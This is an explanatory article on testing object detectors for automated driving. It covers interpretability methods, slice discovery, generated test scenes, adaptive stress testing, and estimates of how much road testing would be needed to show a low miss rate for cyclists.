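In an invented example, engineers test a detector on 1,200 images of cyclists, all at similar distances and in similar light. In 400 images the cyclist is in full view, and the detector finds 92% of them. In another 400, a low branch or an open tailgate hides the upper half, including the torso, and the detector finds 91%. In the last 400, a parked car hides the lower half, including both wheels, and it finds 62%. With groups of this size, chance would typically shift each figure by no more than 5 points. The amount hidden cannot explain the drop to 62%, because it is the same in the last two groups.

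The engineers now compare the cyclists behind parked cars that the detector found with those it missed. When a small part of a wheel is visible, the wheel feature contributes more to the score and the detector succeeds more often. But a feature for road surface shows the same pattern. A parked car hides both the wheels and the road around them, so the detector may depend on either. It could have learned that cyclists are upright figures with tarmac beneath them, in which case it might also miss cyclists on brick-paved streets.

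Such comparisons can also turn up features that differ by chance. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes such a comparison for robots, with 2,048 sparse features and 500 attempts at a task. If none of those features were related to success, about 100 would still pass a conventional 5% significance test. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which examines a model that detects construction-site hazards, guards against this by ranking features on one set of data and evaluating them on another.

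To separate wheels from road, the engineers have to change one and leave the other alone. They edit the 400 images of fully visible cyclists:

| Edit | Expected recall if the detector relies on wheels | Expected recall if it relies on road | Measured recall (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Paint road over the wheels | about 62% | about 92% | 65% |
| Keep the wheels, turn the road around them into grass | about 92% | about 62% | 90% |
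| Paint background over the upper half of the cyclist | about 92% | about 92% | 91% |

The second and third rows are evidence that the detector relies on wheels. The last row is a control, since recall would have fallen there too if editing alone lowered it. The engineers can then change the features directly, using the unedited images. Suppose that recall falls to 66% when they set the wheel feature to zero but stays at 91% when they set the road feature to zero. Edited images may look unnatural, and a feature may represent more than its name suggests. Because the two methods have these different weaknesses, agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone.

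The engineers can now hypothesize that, by day and at these distances, the detector finds only about 65% of cyclists whose wheels are hidden, regardless of what hides them or what the road looks like. They can test this on new images. If they are right, recall should also be low for cyclists behind hedges and low walls, and for cargo bikes with panels over their wheels, but normal for cyclists on brick or gravel whose wheels are visible. They could then try to fix the problem by training the detector on more cyclists with hidden wheels. However, the hypothesis covers only a condition they already suspected, and finding others takes a wider search.

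### Context in detectors and classifiers

Real detectors depend on context. Dreyer and colleagues gave each feature a context score, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box. They checked the scores by altering the background and measuring how much each feature's relevance changed. The scores had a correlation with these changes of 0.71 for YOLOv6 and 0.80 for YOLOv5. Some of the features that YOLOv6 used to detect people responded to things around the person, including kites, horses and splashing water.

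The detector also used features of dogs to detect frisbees. When the researchers painted the dog out of one image, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. However, setting the dog features to zero lowered the frisbee score by only about 6% on average in images that contained a dog, and made no significant difference in images without one. The single image is therefore good evidence that a missing dog can cause a miss, but not that it often does, since a small drop causes a miss only when the score is already close to the threshold.

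The same study suggests where to expect such dependence. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Removing the person features hurt surfboard detection more than removing the surfboard features hurt person detection. In some images, switching off just three background features made the detector miss the surfboard. People appeared in such varied surroundings that no single setting was a reliable cue. By the same reasoning, a detector trained mainly on cyclists in marked bike lanes may depend on the markings.

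Checking features one by one takes a lot of work. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate much of it. Their software collects the image patches that most strongly activate each unit in a model. A second model then represents these patches in the same space as text, so an engineer can search for units by typing a word such as "watermark". The engineer lists valid and spurious concepts for a class, and the software sorts the units by which list they match and how much they matter.

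The researchers tried this on an image classifier, which labels a whole picture and does not locate objects. The classifier recognised oxen partly by palm trees, carts and people. The researchers then generated pictures with these things but no ox. When the pictures contained only one of them, the scores were easy to tell apart from those of real ox pictures. When they contained all three, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers more than half the time. An audit of 26 further classes found some use of spurious or background features in every class, such as snow for shovels, but did not measure how many errors these features cause.

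SemanticLens also showed that removing units may not fully repair a model. A model for detecting skin cancer had units that responded to rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Removing 40 of the 512 units in one layer slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but adding a red tint to images still cut accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20 percentage points. Only retraining on images with artificial rulers, plasters and tints made the model much less sensitive to them. The remaining units probably carried some of the same information, so a list of units labelled "red skin" did not fully explain how the model used red skin.

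### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

In 2026 researchers began to apply sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car and do not have to produce a list of objects first. The findings are therefore more about how the models choose a path than about missed objects, but the methods would also apply to object detectors.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) carried out both kinds of intervention from the wheel example. They trained autoencoders on a model that uses a single front camera. They edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, kept the car's route and past motion fixed, and recorded which features changed. In a separate test, they raised each of the most responsive features and measured whether the model braked harder. If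 a feature stands for "reason to stop", it should rise when a pedestrian appears, and raising it should make the car brake.

The two tests agreed in direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the sizes of the two effects was 0.17, so a feature's response to the edit accounted for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Imperfect image edits may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, a feature that activates when a pedestrian is added is far from certain to make the car stop. Many of the features also depended little on the camera images. When the researchers recombined images, routes and past motion, about two thirds of the variation in the features came from route and motion alone.

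Motzkus and Bernhard found a more specific fault in one of their models, which gives each possible path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying traffic lights and so on. A group of features for "car ahead" affected the collision scores, as it should, and affected them more strongly for paths that would hit the car. But the same features also influenced the traffic-light score, probably because a car close in front in the training data often means a queue at a junction. If so, the model should judge a red light less reliably when no car is waiting at it, which researchers could test by editing images.

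They also removed each camera's input in turn and recorded which features changed. In another model, removing the rear camera changed nothing, so the model had apparently learned not to use it. An engineer who relied on that camera to detect cyclists approaching from behind would have been mistaken, and ordinary test scores would have revealed the problem only if the test included scenes where the rear view mattered.

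### Can a convincing explanation be wrong?

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues reported that some widely used heat-map methods gave nearly the same picture after the model's learned weights were replaced with random ones. Such a map cannot be describing what the model learned. It may only trace the edges of objects, which looks plausible to a person who expects the detector to respond to the object. Running the same test on every method before using it can reveal this problem. D-RISE passed when Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a randomised detector and got unintelligible maps. For the gradient-based maps in *DExT*, the result depended on the object. On images of marine debris, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the maps for a chain differed clearly between the random and the trained detector, but those for a small hook differed much less. A method that passes on cars may therefore still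 need checking on cyclists.

Feature-level methods have a different weakness in that their features can change with the settings. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, and how two things that often occur together may merge into a single feature. Merging would be a problem in the cyclist example, because wheels and road nearly always occur together and a feature labelled "wheel" might contain both. Motzkus and Bernhard saw splitting in their model. With 256 features, single features tracked the car's speed, acceleration and route with an average correlation of 0.85. With 1,024 features, the correlation fell to between 0.76 and 0.80 because the information had spread across more features.

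Labels can also be wrong, since people usually name a feature after the images that activate it most strongly. To test a label, a judge can predict from it alone which new examples will activate the feature, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes for language models. If the "wheel" feature also activates for manhole covers, the judge's predictions for those images will be wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from robotics, reporting that many features kept a single meaning in episodes outside the data used to find them. But *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a coherent set of top images does not establish that the feature influences the output, so the interventions remain necessary even when the label is correct.

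The most serious objection for safety is that the list of features may be incomplete. The type of autoencoder Motzkus and Bernhard chose reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the model's activations with 256 features, but they consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning. Accurate reconstruction also does not guarantee that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none despite good reconstructions. When some features were more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

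Both driving studies used versions of TopK, so the worst of these results may not apply to them. But even TopK lost more than half of the features in the more realistic setting, mostly rare ones. A theoretical analysis, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reaches the related conclusion that features overlapping with many others come out weaker than they should, and that some vanish. In driving, a feature that matters only for a child on a cargo bike may well be lost, because the training data contain so few examples.

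Engineers can reduce the risk of missing a feature that the model uses. SemanticLens flags influential units that match none of the listed concepts so that a person can inspect them, which is how the researchers discovered that the model relied on palm trees when classifying images as ox. Image edits do not require a list of features. If painting out the wheels causes misses, the detector depends on something in that region, whether or not an autoencoder has found a feature for it. Neither approach can establish that nothing has been missed. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no general theorem guarantees that the features recovered from a model are unique and complete, and failure to find a clean feature does not prove that the model lacks one.

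### From a cause to a rate

In the wheel example, the engineers identify a cause of the misses, the detector's dependence on visible wheels, and predict a recall of about 65% when the wheels are hidden. To work out how many misses this causes on the road, they also need to know how often cyclists' wheels are hidden there. Recall was 30 percentage points lower for cyclists behind parked cars than for those in full view. If the wheels are hidden in one in 100 images of cyclists on the car's routes, the dependence adds 0.3 points to the overall miss rate. If they are hidden in one in five, it adds 6 points. The engineers cannot estimate this share from the 1,200 test images, because they chose those images to form three equal groups.

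Retraining might then raise recall for cyclists whose wheels are hidden from 62% to 90%, and a fresh set of images could confirm the improvement. The detector would still miss some cyclists for reasons nobody had investigated, and the explanation of the wheel failure can't be used to estimate how many.

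## How do testers search for failures that ordinary test data miss?

Engineers who have traced one group of misses to hidden wheels still have to find the causes that nobody suspects. Ordinary test data help little when those causes are rare. If one cyclist in 20,000 rides a cargo bike past a hedge at dusk, a random test set of 10,000 cyclists will probably contain no example. Testers can search for such failures deliberately by sorting existing errors into groups, generating images to specification, writing a program that varies a scene, or using an optimiser to find disturbances that make the model fail.

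### Grouping errors that look alike

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a property, such as scenes of cyclists passing hedges. Testers can compute the miss rate for any slice that annotators have labelled, but annotators rarely label hedges. Slice discovery methods search for slices where the model performs poorly without needing such labels.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts each test image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings, and a phrase gets an embedding close to those of the images it describes. The software then sorts the images into groups. For each image and each group it computes

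P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(true label | group)^γ × P(model's answer | group)^γ

An image's score is the sum of this product over all groups, and the software adjusts the groups to make the images' scores as high as possible. With γ at zero, it would group images that look alike, regardless of the model's output. A larger γ favours groups in which the model makes the same kind of error. To name a group, the software subtracts the class's average embedding from the group's and picks the phrase that best matches the result. For a group of missed cyclists, that phrase might be "hedge".

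Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a classifier and at least one slice, or subset of the data, on which they knew the classifier did badly. They formed candidate slices on one part of the data and checked them on another. Their method, Domino, found the weak slice in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. The rare slices in these tests still made up between 1% and 10% of their class, and many dangerous situations on the road are much rarer. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give "a false sense of security".

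Failures are harder to find in object detectors, because a detector may miss only one of twenty objects in a street image. *VISLIX* (2025) groups individual errors and includes the area around each one. In one example, the wider view showed that three barrels causing a false alarm were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the names of possible slices and then looks for matching errors. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, some from general knowledge ("bicycle at night") and others from captions of the test images. A second model, which can answer questions about images, scores how well each object fits a condition, from 0 to 1. If the condition contributes to errors, they should become more frequent as the score rises.

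To test GH-ESD, three researchers sorted detectors' errors on about 12,000 images into 21 slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. GH-ESD produced 102 proposed slices, which covered 90% of the researchers' slices, and 74% of the proposals were relevant to one of them. A rival method that combines tags produced 3,666 proposals, which covered 71% of the researchers' slices, and 36% of the proposals were relevant. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" do not record what is hiding the bicycle. Real use would be harder than this test, because the researchers had replaced all errors outside their slices with correct answers. The language model used to judge the matches had also been used to help write GH-ESD's hypotheses.

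There is better evidence that the bicycle slice was a real weakness. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images that fitted the slice, and its average precision for bicycles rose to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary further training on bicycle images. They could not confirm another plausible weakness, in detecting cars severely hidden by trees, because the data contained too few examples.

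### Generating the missing pictures

Image generators can supply examples that a dataset lacks. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) placed two cars on a plan of a road, computed how they would look from a driver's position, and had a generator paint the surroundings. They created 1,200 scenes that varied in the cars' position, angle, type, colour and size. The generator painted each scene nine times, so that a quirk in one picture would not be mistaken for a weakness of the detector.

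In one scene, the small detector YOLOv5n gave a partly hidden car a 32% probability of being a car, which fell to 0% when slightly more of the car was hidden. Another detector misclassified a partly hidden black sports car as a boat, and changing the car's colour corrected the error.

The detectors also ranked differently on the generated scenes. YOLOv5x6 had a higher benchmark score than a version of Faster R-CNN, 54% against 47%, but on the generated scenes its confidence in the cars averaged 68%, compared with 89% for Faster R-CNN. Part of this gap may arise because confidence scales differ between detectors.

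Results on generated images are useful only if they also hold for real ones. To check this, Boreiko and colleagues cut real cars out of photographs and pasted one in front of another, producing 600 images with varying occlusion. The ranking of occlusion's effects was nearly the same as in the generated images, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They checked only cars seen from the side and did not test the other properties.

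In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used 5,453 generated pictures to test nine detectors that find vehicles from the air. All nine were weak on urban scenes, and seven were weak on industrial scenes. The researchers then collected about 2,000 real photographs of each kind of scene where detectors were weak and added them to the training data. Average precision rose noticeably for eight of the nine detectors, by up to 13 points. For one of the three original training sets, the researchers also tried adding the same number of randomly chosen photographs, which made two of the three detector designs worse in most kinds of scene. Since the researchers measured the 13-point gain on generated pictures, it does not show how much the detectors improved on real ones.

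Testers can also edit one part of a real photograph, but the image editor may alter regions it should have left alone. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "edits leakage" in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. If an editor adds a hedge but also blurs a cyclist's helmet, testers may blame the hedge for a miss that the blur caused. In *TrafficImag* (2026), the best image editor succeeded in 90% of attempts to remove a vehicle but only 77% of attempts to insert one, because a new vehicle has to match the lane, scale and lighting. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two people inspected all 1,600 edited driving images, and this manual work limits how far testers can scale up the method.

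### Describing a scene in code

*Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language that gives testers more exact control over test scenes. A Scenic program describes a range of scenes and the probability of each variation. The software samples scenes from that range, and a simulator turns them into images with exact labels.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, wrote a program that generates scenes of a car jutting out from a traffic island. The program picks a random spot on the island, turns the car by up to 90 degrees either way and chooses a time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. It rejects any scene in which the car is partly out of view, closer than 5 metres or farther than 20. The researchers rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and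 ran the detector SqueezeDet on them. They counted an image as a failure if a combined score for precision and recall was 0.8 or lower, so false alarms as well as missed cars could cause a failure. SqueezeDet failed on 34.7% of the images.

Software then searched 950 images for simple rules that separated failures from successes. The researchers tried four versions of this search, added each resulting rule to the program and generated 500 new images per rule. The rule that produced the most failures required a car of one particular model, in a certain part of the island and less than 8.84 metres away. The detector failed on 87.2% of its images. Few engineers would have guessed this rule, because close cars are usually easier to detect.

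The method did less well on a scene in which one car hides another, where the best rule raised the failure rate only from 27.7% to 44.9%. The game also added pedestrians that the program had not specified, and the detector often mistook them for cars. A rule can include only properties that testers have recorded, so a program that never varies a cyclist's clothing cannot reveal that a detector tends to miss cyclists in dark coats.

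When a detector fails on a scene from a video game, the game's graphics may be the cause. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses Scenic programs to search labelled real recordings for matching scenes. If the recordings contain any, testers can check whether the detector fails on those too.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

In adaptive stress testing, an optimiser uses the outcome of each trial to choose the next, whereas a scene program draws each sample independently. Engineers first applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) formally defines the goal as finding the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

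Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied this to a system that detects and tracks vehicles with lidar and predicts their paths. At each step the optimiser disturbs the lidar data and receives a reward:

- log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance, if the system has not yet failed
- 0 if the system has failed
- a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure

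Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the optimiser earns the most by causing a failure through likely disturbances.

In one experiment, each lidar point on a turning vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing. If the vehicle has m points, the probability that a particular set of n disappears is 0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ, so each additional missing point makes the disturbance nine times less likely. The optimiser began by removing points in every frame and eventually found that removing 15 points in a single frame was enough to make the detector get the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees. The system then predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. A rival method that ignores probability removed 112 points.

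The researchers then simulated rain on 123 recorded scenes. A failure meant losing track of a vehicle, placing it more than 2 metres from its true position or badly mispredicting its path. In heavy rain, adaptive stress testing found a failure in 51% of the scenes, compared with 25% for the same number of random trials. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. Which failure counts as most likely depends on the rain model, so if that model is unrealistic, the failure may be too.

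Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, note that the optimiser also tends to find collisions that no car could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. For example, it might keep producing cyclists who swerve into the car's path at the last instant. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the reward. *Dynasto* (2026) also aims for varied and plausible failures, by training an adversary's behaviour and separately searching over the starting positions. Industry has been slower to adopt such methods. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners thought that a simulated pedestrian trained to cause collisions was useful, but they were not using it.

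### An occlusion test for the cyclist

With any of these methods that create scenes, testers have to decide what to vary. For the cyclist who emerges from behind a van, a scene program might vary five properties:

| Property | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cyclist hidden | 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% | 10 |
| Part hidden first | front, rear, top, bottom | 4 |
| Light | sun, cloud, dusk, night with street lamps, night with headlights only | 5 |
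| Distance | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 metres | 5 |
| Clothing | black, white, red, patterned, high-visibility | 5 |

That gives 10 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 combinations. With a hundred images of each, testers could measure a recall of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, and the whole test would need 500,000 images. The results could show, for instance, whether the weakness with hidden wheels that the engineers inferred from the detector's features also exists at night and at 50 metres. Adding three kinds of weather and four kinds of bicycle would raise the total to 60,000 combinations and six million images.

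Testers can save effort by requiring only that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. In the original grid, 50 well-chosen combinations are enough. But this smaller test could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as black clothing, dusk and a hidden front wheel.

### Why search results need new data

Suppose the detector misses 10% of cyclists in each of the 5,000 combinations. By chance, about 1% of the combinations will still show 18 or more misses in their 100 images, so a tester who uses a 1% significance level will report about 50 weaknesses, none of them real. If the tester generates another 100 images for each of those 50 combinations, they should average about 10 misses, and probably at most one will fail again.

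Real weaknesses also need a second test. The first measurement tends to exaggerate them because the tester selected the combinations with the worst results. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring each rule on images they had not used to derive it. But 87.2% is the highest of the four results on those images, so it may still be slightly too high.

When new data are unavailable, testers can apply a stricter statistical threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, for example, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Zhang and colleagues found that one version of their method gave stable results under this procedure. However, a stricter threshold makes it harder to confirm real weaknesses that have few examples, which are often the ones testers are looking for.

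Even after confirming a weakness, testers cannot infer an error rate on the road from it, because they chose the mix of images, as in the wheel example. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, changing the mix raised the same detector's failure rate from 34.7% to 87.2%. Averaging over the 5,000 combinations would also be misleading, since a cyclist who is 95% hidden at night would count as much as one who is 5% hidden in sunshine. Testers can reweight simulated failures to estimate a rate, but only if they know how often each condition occurs on the road.

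### How much remains unfound?

A search that stops finding failures may have run out of failures or only out of ideas. Good–Turing estimation addresses this with a sample from natural use. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014), and it estimates the chance that the next animal in a survey will belong to a species nobody has yet seen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how the same reasoning applies to software. For failures, the estimate is

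chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ failure modes seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

Suppose a fleet records 400,000 encounters with cyclists in normal driving, and the detector misses the cyclist in 200 of them. Engineers sort the misses into 42 failure modes, 24 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next miss belongs to a new failure mode is about 24 ÷ 200, or 12%.

The modes seen once matter because they show how often the rest of the record would have left the engineers unprepared for a miss. For 24 of the 200 misses, the other 199 include no example of the same mode. The estimate also implies that if the engineers fixed all 42 known modes perfectly and introduced no new ones, unknown modes would still cause about 24 misses in 400,000 encounters, or one in 17,000.

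The calculation works only if the misses come from natural driving. Adding failures from adaptive stress testing would distort it, because an optimiser finds them through a targeted search. The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide the failure modes. If they treat "hidden by a hedge" and "hidden by a wall" as one mode, fewer modes will have occurred only once and the estimate will fall, even though the detector is no safer.

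*Assurances in Software Testing* also covers testing that has exposed no failures. Testers count the kinds of behaviour they have seen, including harmless ones, and treat the estimated chance of seeing a new kind as an upper bound on the chance of a failure. This bound is less reassuring for a learned detector, which may miss a cyclist in a kind of situation where it has already found a hundred others.

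Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, has argued that finding and fixing failures one at a time can be very slow. The reason is that the distribution of failures may have a heavy tail, meaning that many individually rare failure modes together cause a large share of the failures. The following invented example compares two detectors with the same miss rate:

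| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failure modes | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each mode causes a miss | once in 100,000 encounters | once in 100 million encounters |
| Overall miss rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Misses in the first million encounters | about 100 | about 100 |
| Failure modes found | 10 | about 100 |
| Good–Turing chance that the next miss is new | close to 0% | about 99% |
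| Reduction in the miss rate after fixing every mode found | almost 100% | about 1% |

For detector B, halving the miss rate would take about 69 million encounters, even if the engineers fixed each failure mode as soon as it appeared. At ten encounters an hour, that is 6.9 million hours of driving. Simulation can shorten that time, but only for failure modes that depend on something the testers thought to simulate.

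Koopman's argument is weaker if many failure modes share a cause. Training on more cyclists with hidden wheels might fix misses behind hedges, walls and parked cars at once. But retraining can also do harm. In the EuroCity experiment, training on more heavily occluded pedestrians slightly raised the miss rate for less occluded ones. After retraining, the engineers would need a new natural sample to estimate how much remains unfound, because results from the old one apply to the previous detector.

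## How low must the error rate be, and how much testing would show it?

The required size of that new sample depends on the miss rate the engineers want to demonstrate. A regulator could set the limit. If none does, the engineers can derive a target from the number of people that human drivers kill.

### From road deaths to a miss rate

Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out how rarely a perception model would have to miss people to be no riskier than a human driver. He starts from US figures for 2020, when human drivers caused 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or about one in every 1.8 million hours. He then assumes that a car in city traffic, at night or in bad weather makes 100 safety-critical decisions an hour, such as whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a human being. If every miss kills someone, the car matches human drivers only if

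miss rate per decision ≤ deaths per hour ÷ decisions per hour = 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁹

That is one miss in about 180 million decisions. For a highway in daylight and good visibility, Lala assumes ten decisions an hour, which gives a limit of one miss in 18 million. He notes that a miss rate of 0.01% to 0.1% counts as excellent for most learned models. That is 1,800 to 180,000 times higher than these limits allow.

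The number of decisions is a rough guess. Lala thinks a driver in difficult conditions probably makes a critical decision every few seconds, and at 1,000 decisions an hour the limit would fall to 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. But many of those decisions would concern objects such as plastic bags, with no person present for the detector to miss.

The assumption that every miss kills matters more. A detector that overlooks a cyclist in one frame gets another chance a twentieth of a second later. If it keeps missing her, she may still swerve or pass in front of the car in time, and if the car hits her, she may survive. A more realistic calculation includes these steps:

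deaths per hour = decisions per hour × miss rate × chance that the miss persists until the car can no longer stop × chance that a collision follows × chance that the collision is fatal

Crash statistics give a starting point for the last step. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 900,509 cases of a human driver being involved in a police-reported crash in the areas they examined. Of these, 4,895 (0.54%) involved a fatal crash. That share is probably far too low for a missed cyclist, because only about 3% of the cases involved a cyclist or pedestrian, and human drivers often brake before they hit someone, while a car that has not detected a cyclist hits her at full speed. The table therefore uses 0.54% in a lenient version and 20% in a strict one. The 20% and the chances in the first two rows are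 invented.

| | Lala | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the miss persists | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that a collision follows | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the collision is fatal | 100% | 0.54% | 20% |
| Deaths per miss | 1 | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 20 |
| Allowed miss rate | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9 million |

Under the lenient assumptions, a detector at the better end of what Lala calls excellent would already match human drivers, but under the strict ones it would have to be about 900 times better. The strict assumptions are more realistic for the cyclist who rides out from behind the van. She is in view for only about 14 frames before she reaches the car's path, so a half-second miss may leave too little time to brake.

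Other considerations lower the target. Lala treats all deaths on the road as failures of human perception, but notes that the standard for a machine becomes stricter if perception caused only some of them. Part of a car's allowance must also cover faults in planning, steering and brakes. The car in the earlier example meets ten cyclists an hour. If its manufacturer allots a tenth of all permitted deaths to missed cyclists, the allowance is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter. This equals Lala's figure per decision, so the last row of the table also applies to encounters with cyclists. Matching human drivers may not satisfy the public either, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car that has to be ten times safer needs a miss rate ten times lower in every column.

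Lala's figure of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ applies to each decision. At 100 decisions an hour, he allows 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, which is 550 times civil aviation's usual limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, defined ultrareliability as a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. A car that only matches human drivers falls just short of that standard, while a car ten times safer meets it.

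### How many encounters without a miss?

Suppose a detector misses each cyclist with probability p, independently of the others. It finds n cyclists in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers observe n encounters and no misses, they can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean result unlikely. At a confidence level C, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the number of encounters they need:

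n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or about −3, so n is about 3/p. This assumes that the encounters are independent and that the software stays the same during the test. Real tests often violate both assumptions.

Detecting 10,000 hidden cyclists without a miss therefore gives an upper confidence bound on the miss rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,300. If one encounter in 20 involves a hidden cyclist, finding that many would take 200,000 encounters, or 20,000 hours of driving. The result would be impressive, given that YOLOv8x missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians in single images, but the bound would still be three times the lenient target and about 2,700 times the strict one. Meeting the lenient target would take about 30,000 hidden cyclists without a miss. The strict target would take 27 million, and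 Lala's would take 545 million.

The 95% confidence level means that a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the detector meets the target. The test also fails many detectors that do meet the target. One with half the permitted miss rate gets through 3/p encounters without a miss only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about one test in four. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector needs a miss rate about 58 times lower than the target.

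A test that tolerates one miss has to be longer. The chance of seeing at most one miss is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If m = np is the expected number of misses, the probability of at most one miss is approximately e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). This equals 0.05 when m is 4.74, so the testers need about 4.7/p encounters. The same method gives the figures for larger numbers of misses. The last two columns assume ten encounters an hour and a target of one miss in 10 million encounters, which is close to the strict one.

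| Misses during the test | Encounters needed | For a target of 1 in 10 million | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 30 million | 3.0 million hours |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 47 million | 4.7 million hours |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 63 million | 6.3 million hours |
| 5 | 10.5/p | 105 million | 10.5 million hours |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 170 million | 17.0 million hours |

Testers have to choose a row before they begin. If they plan for no misses but extend the test to 4.7/p after one miss, a detector exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

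A large company could collect three million hours of driving. A thousand cars running continuously would take about four months. But someone would also have to check whether the detector missed anyone, and its own output doesn't include the cyclists it failed to detect. At one minute per encounter, checking 30 million recordings would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person.

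### Butler and Finelli's million years

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for tasks such as flight control. They used the strict end of the usual requirement, a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets it fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so testing a single copy until it failed would take an average of 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait for one failure would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. They also note that stopping a test after a single failure gives a very unreliable estimate of the failure rate.

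By the same arithmetic, testing is far more practical for a car that has to match human drivers. At 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, one car would drive for an average of about 207 years before a fatal crash, but a fleet of 10,000 cars would take about eight days. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than this, the fleet would have to drive for 23 days without a death. But the company would have to put all 10,000 cars on public roads before knowing whether they were safe enough. If they were only as safe as human drivers, they would kill an average of three people in those 23 days.

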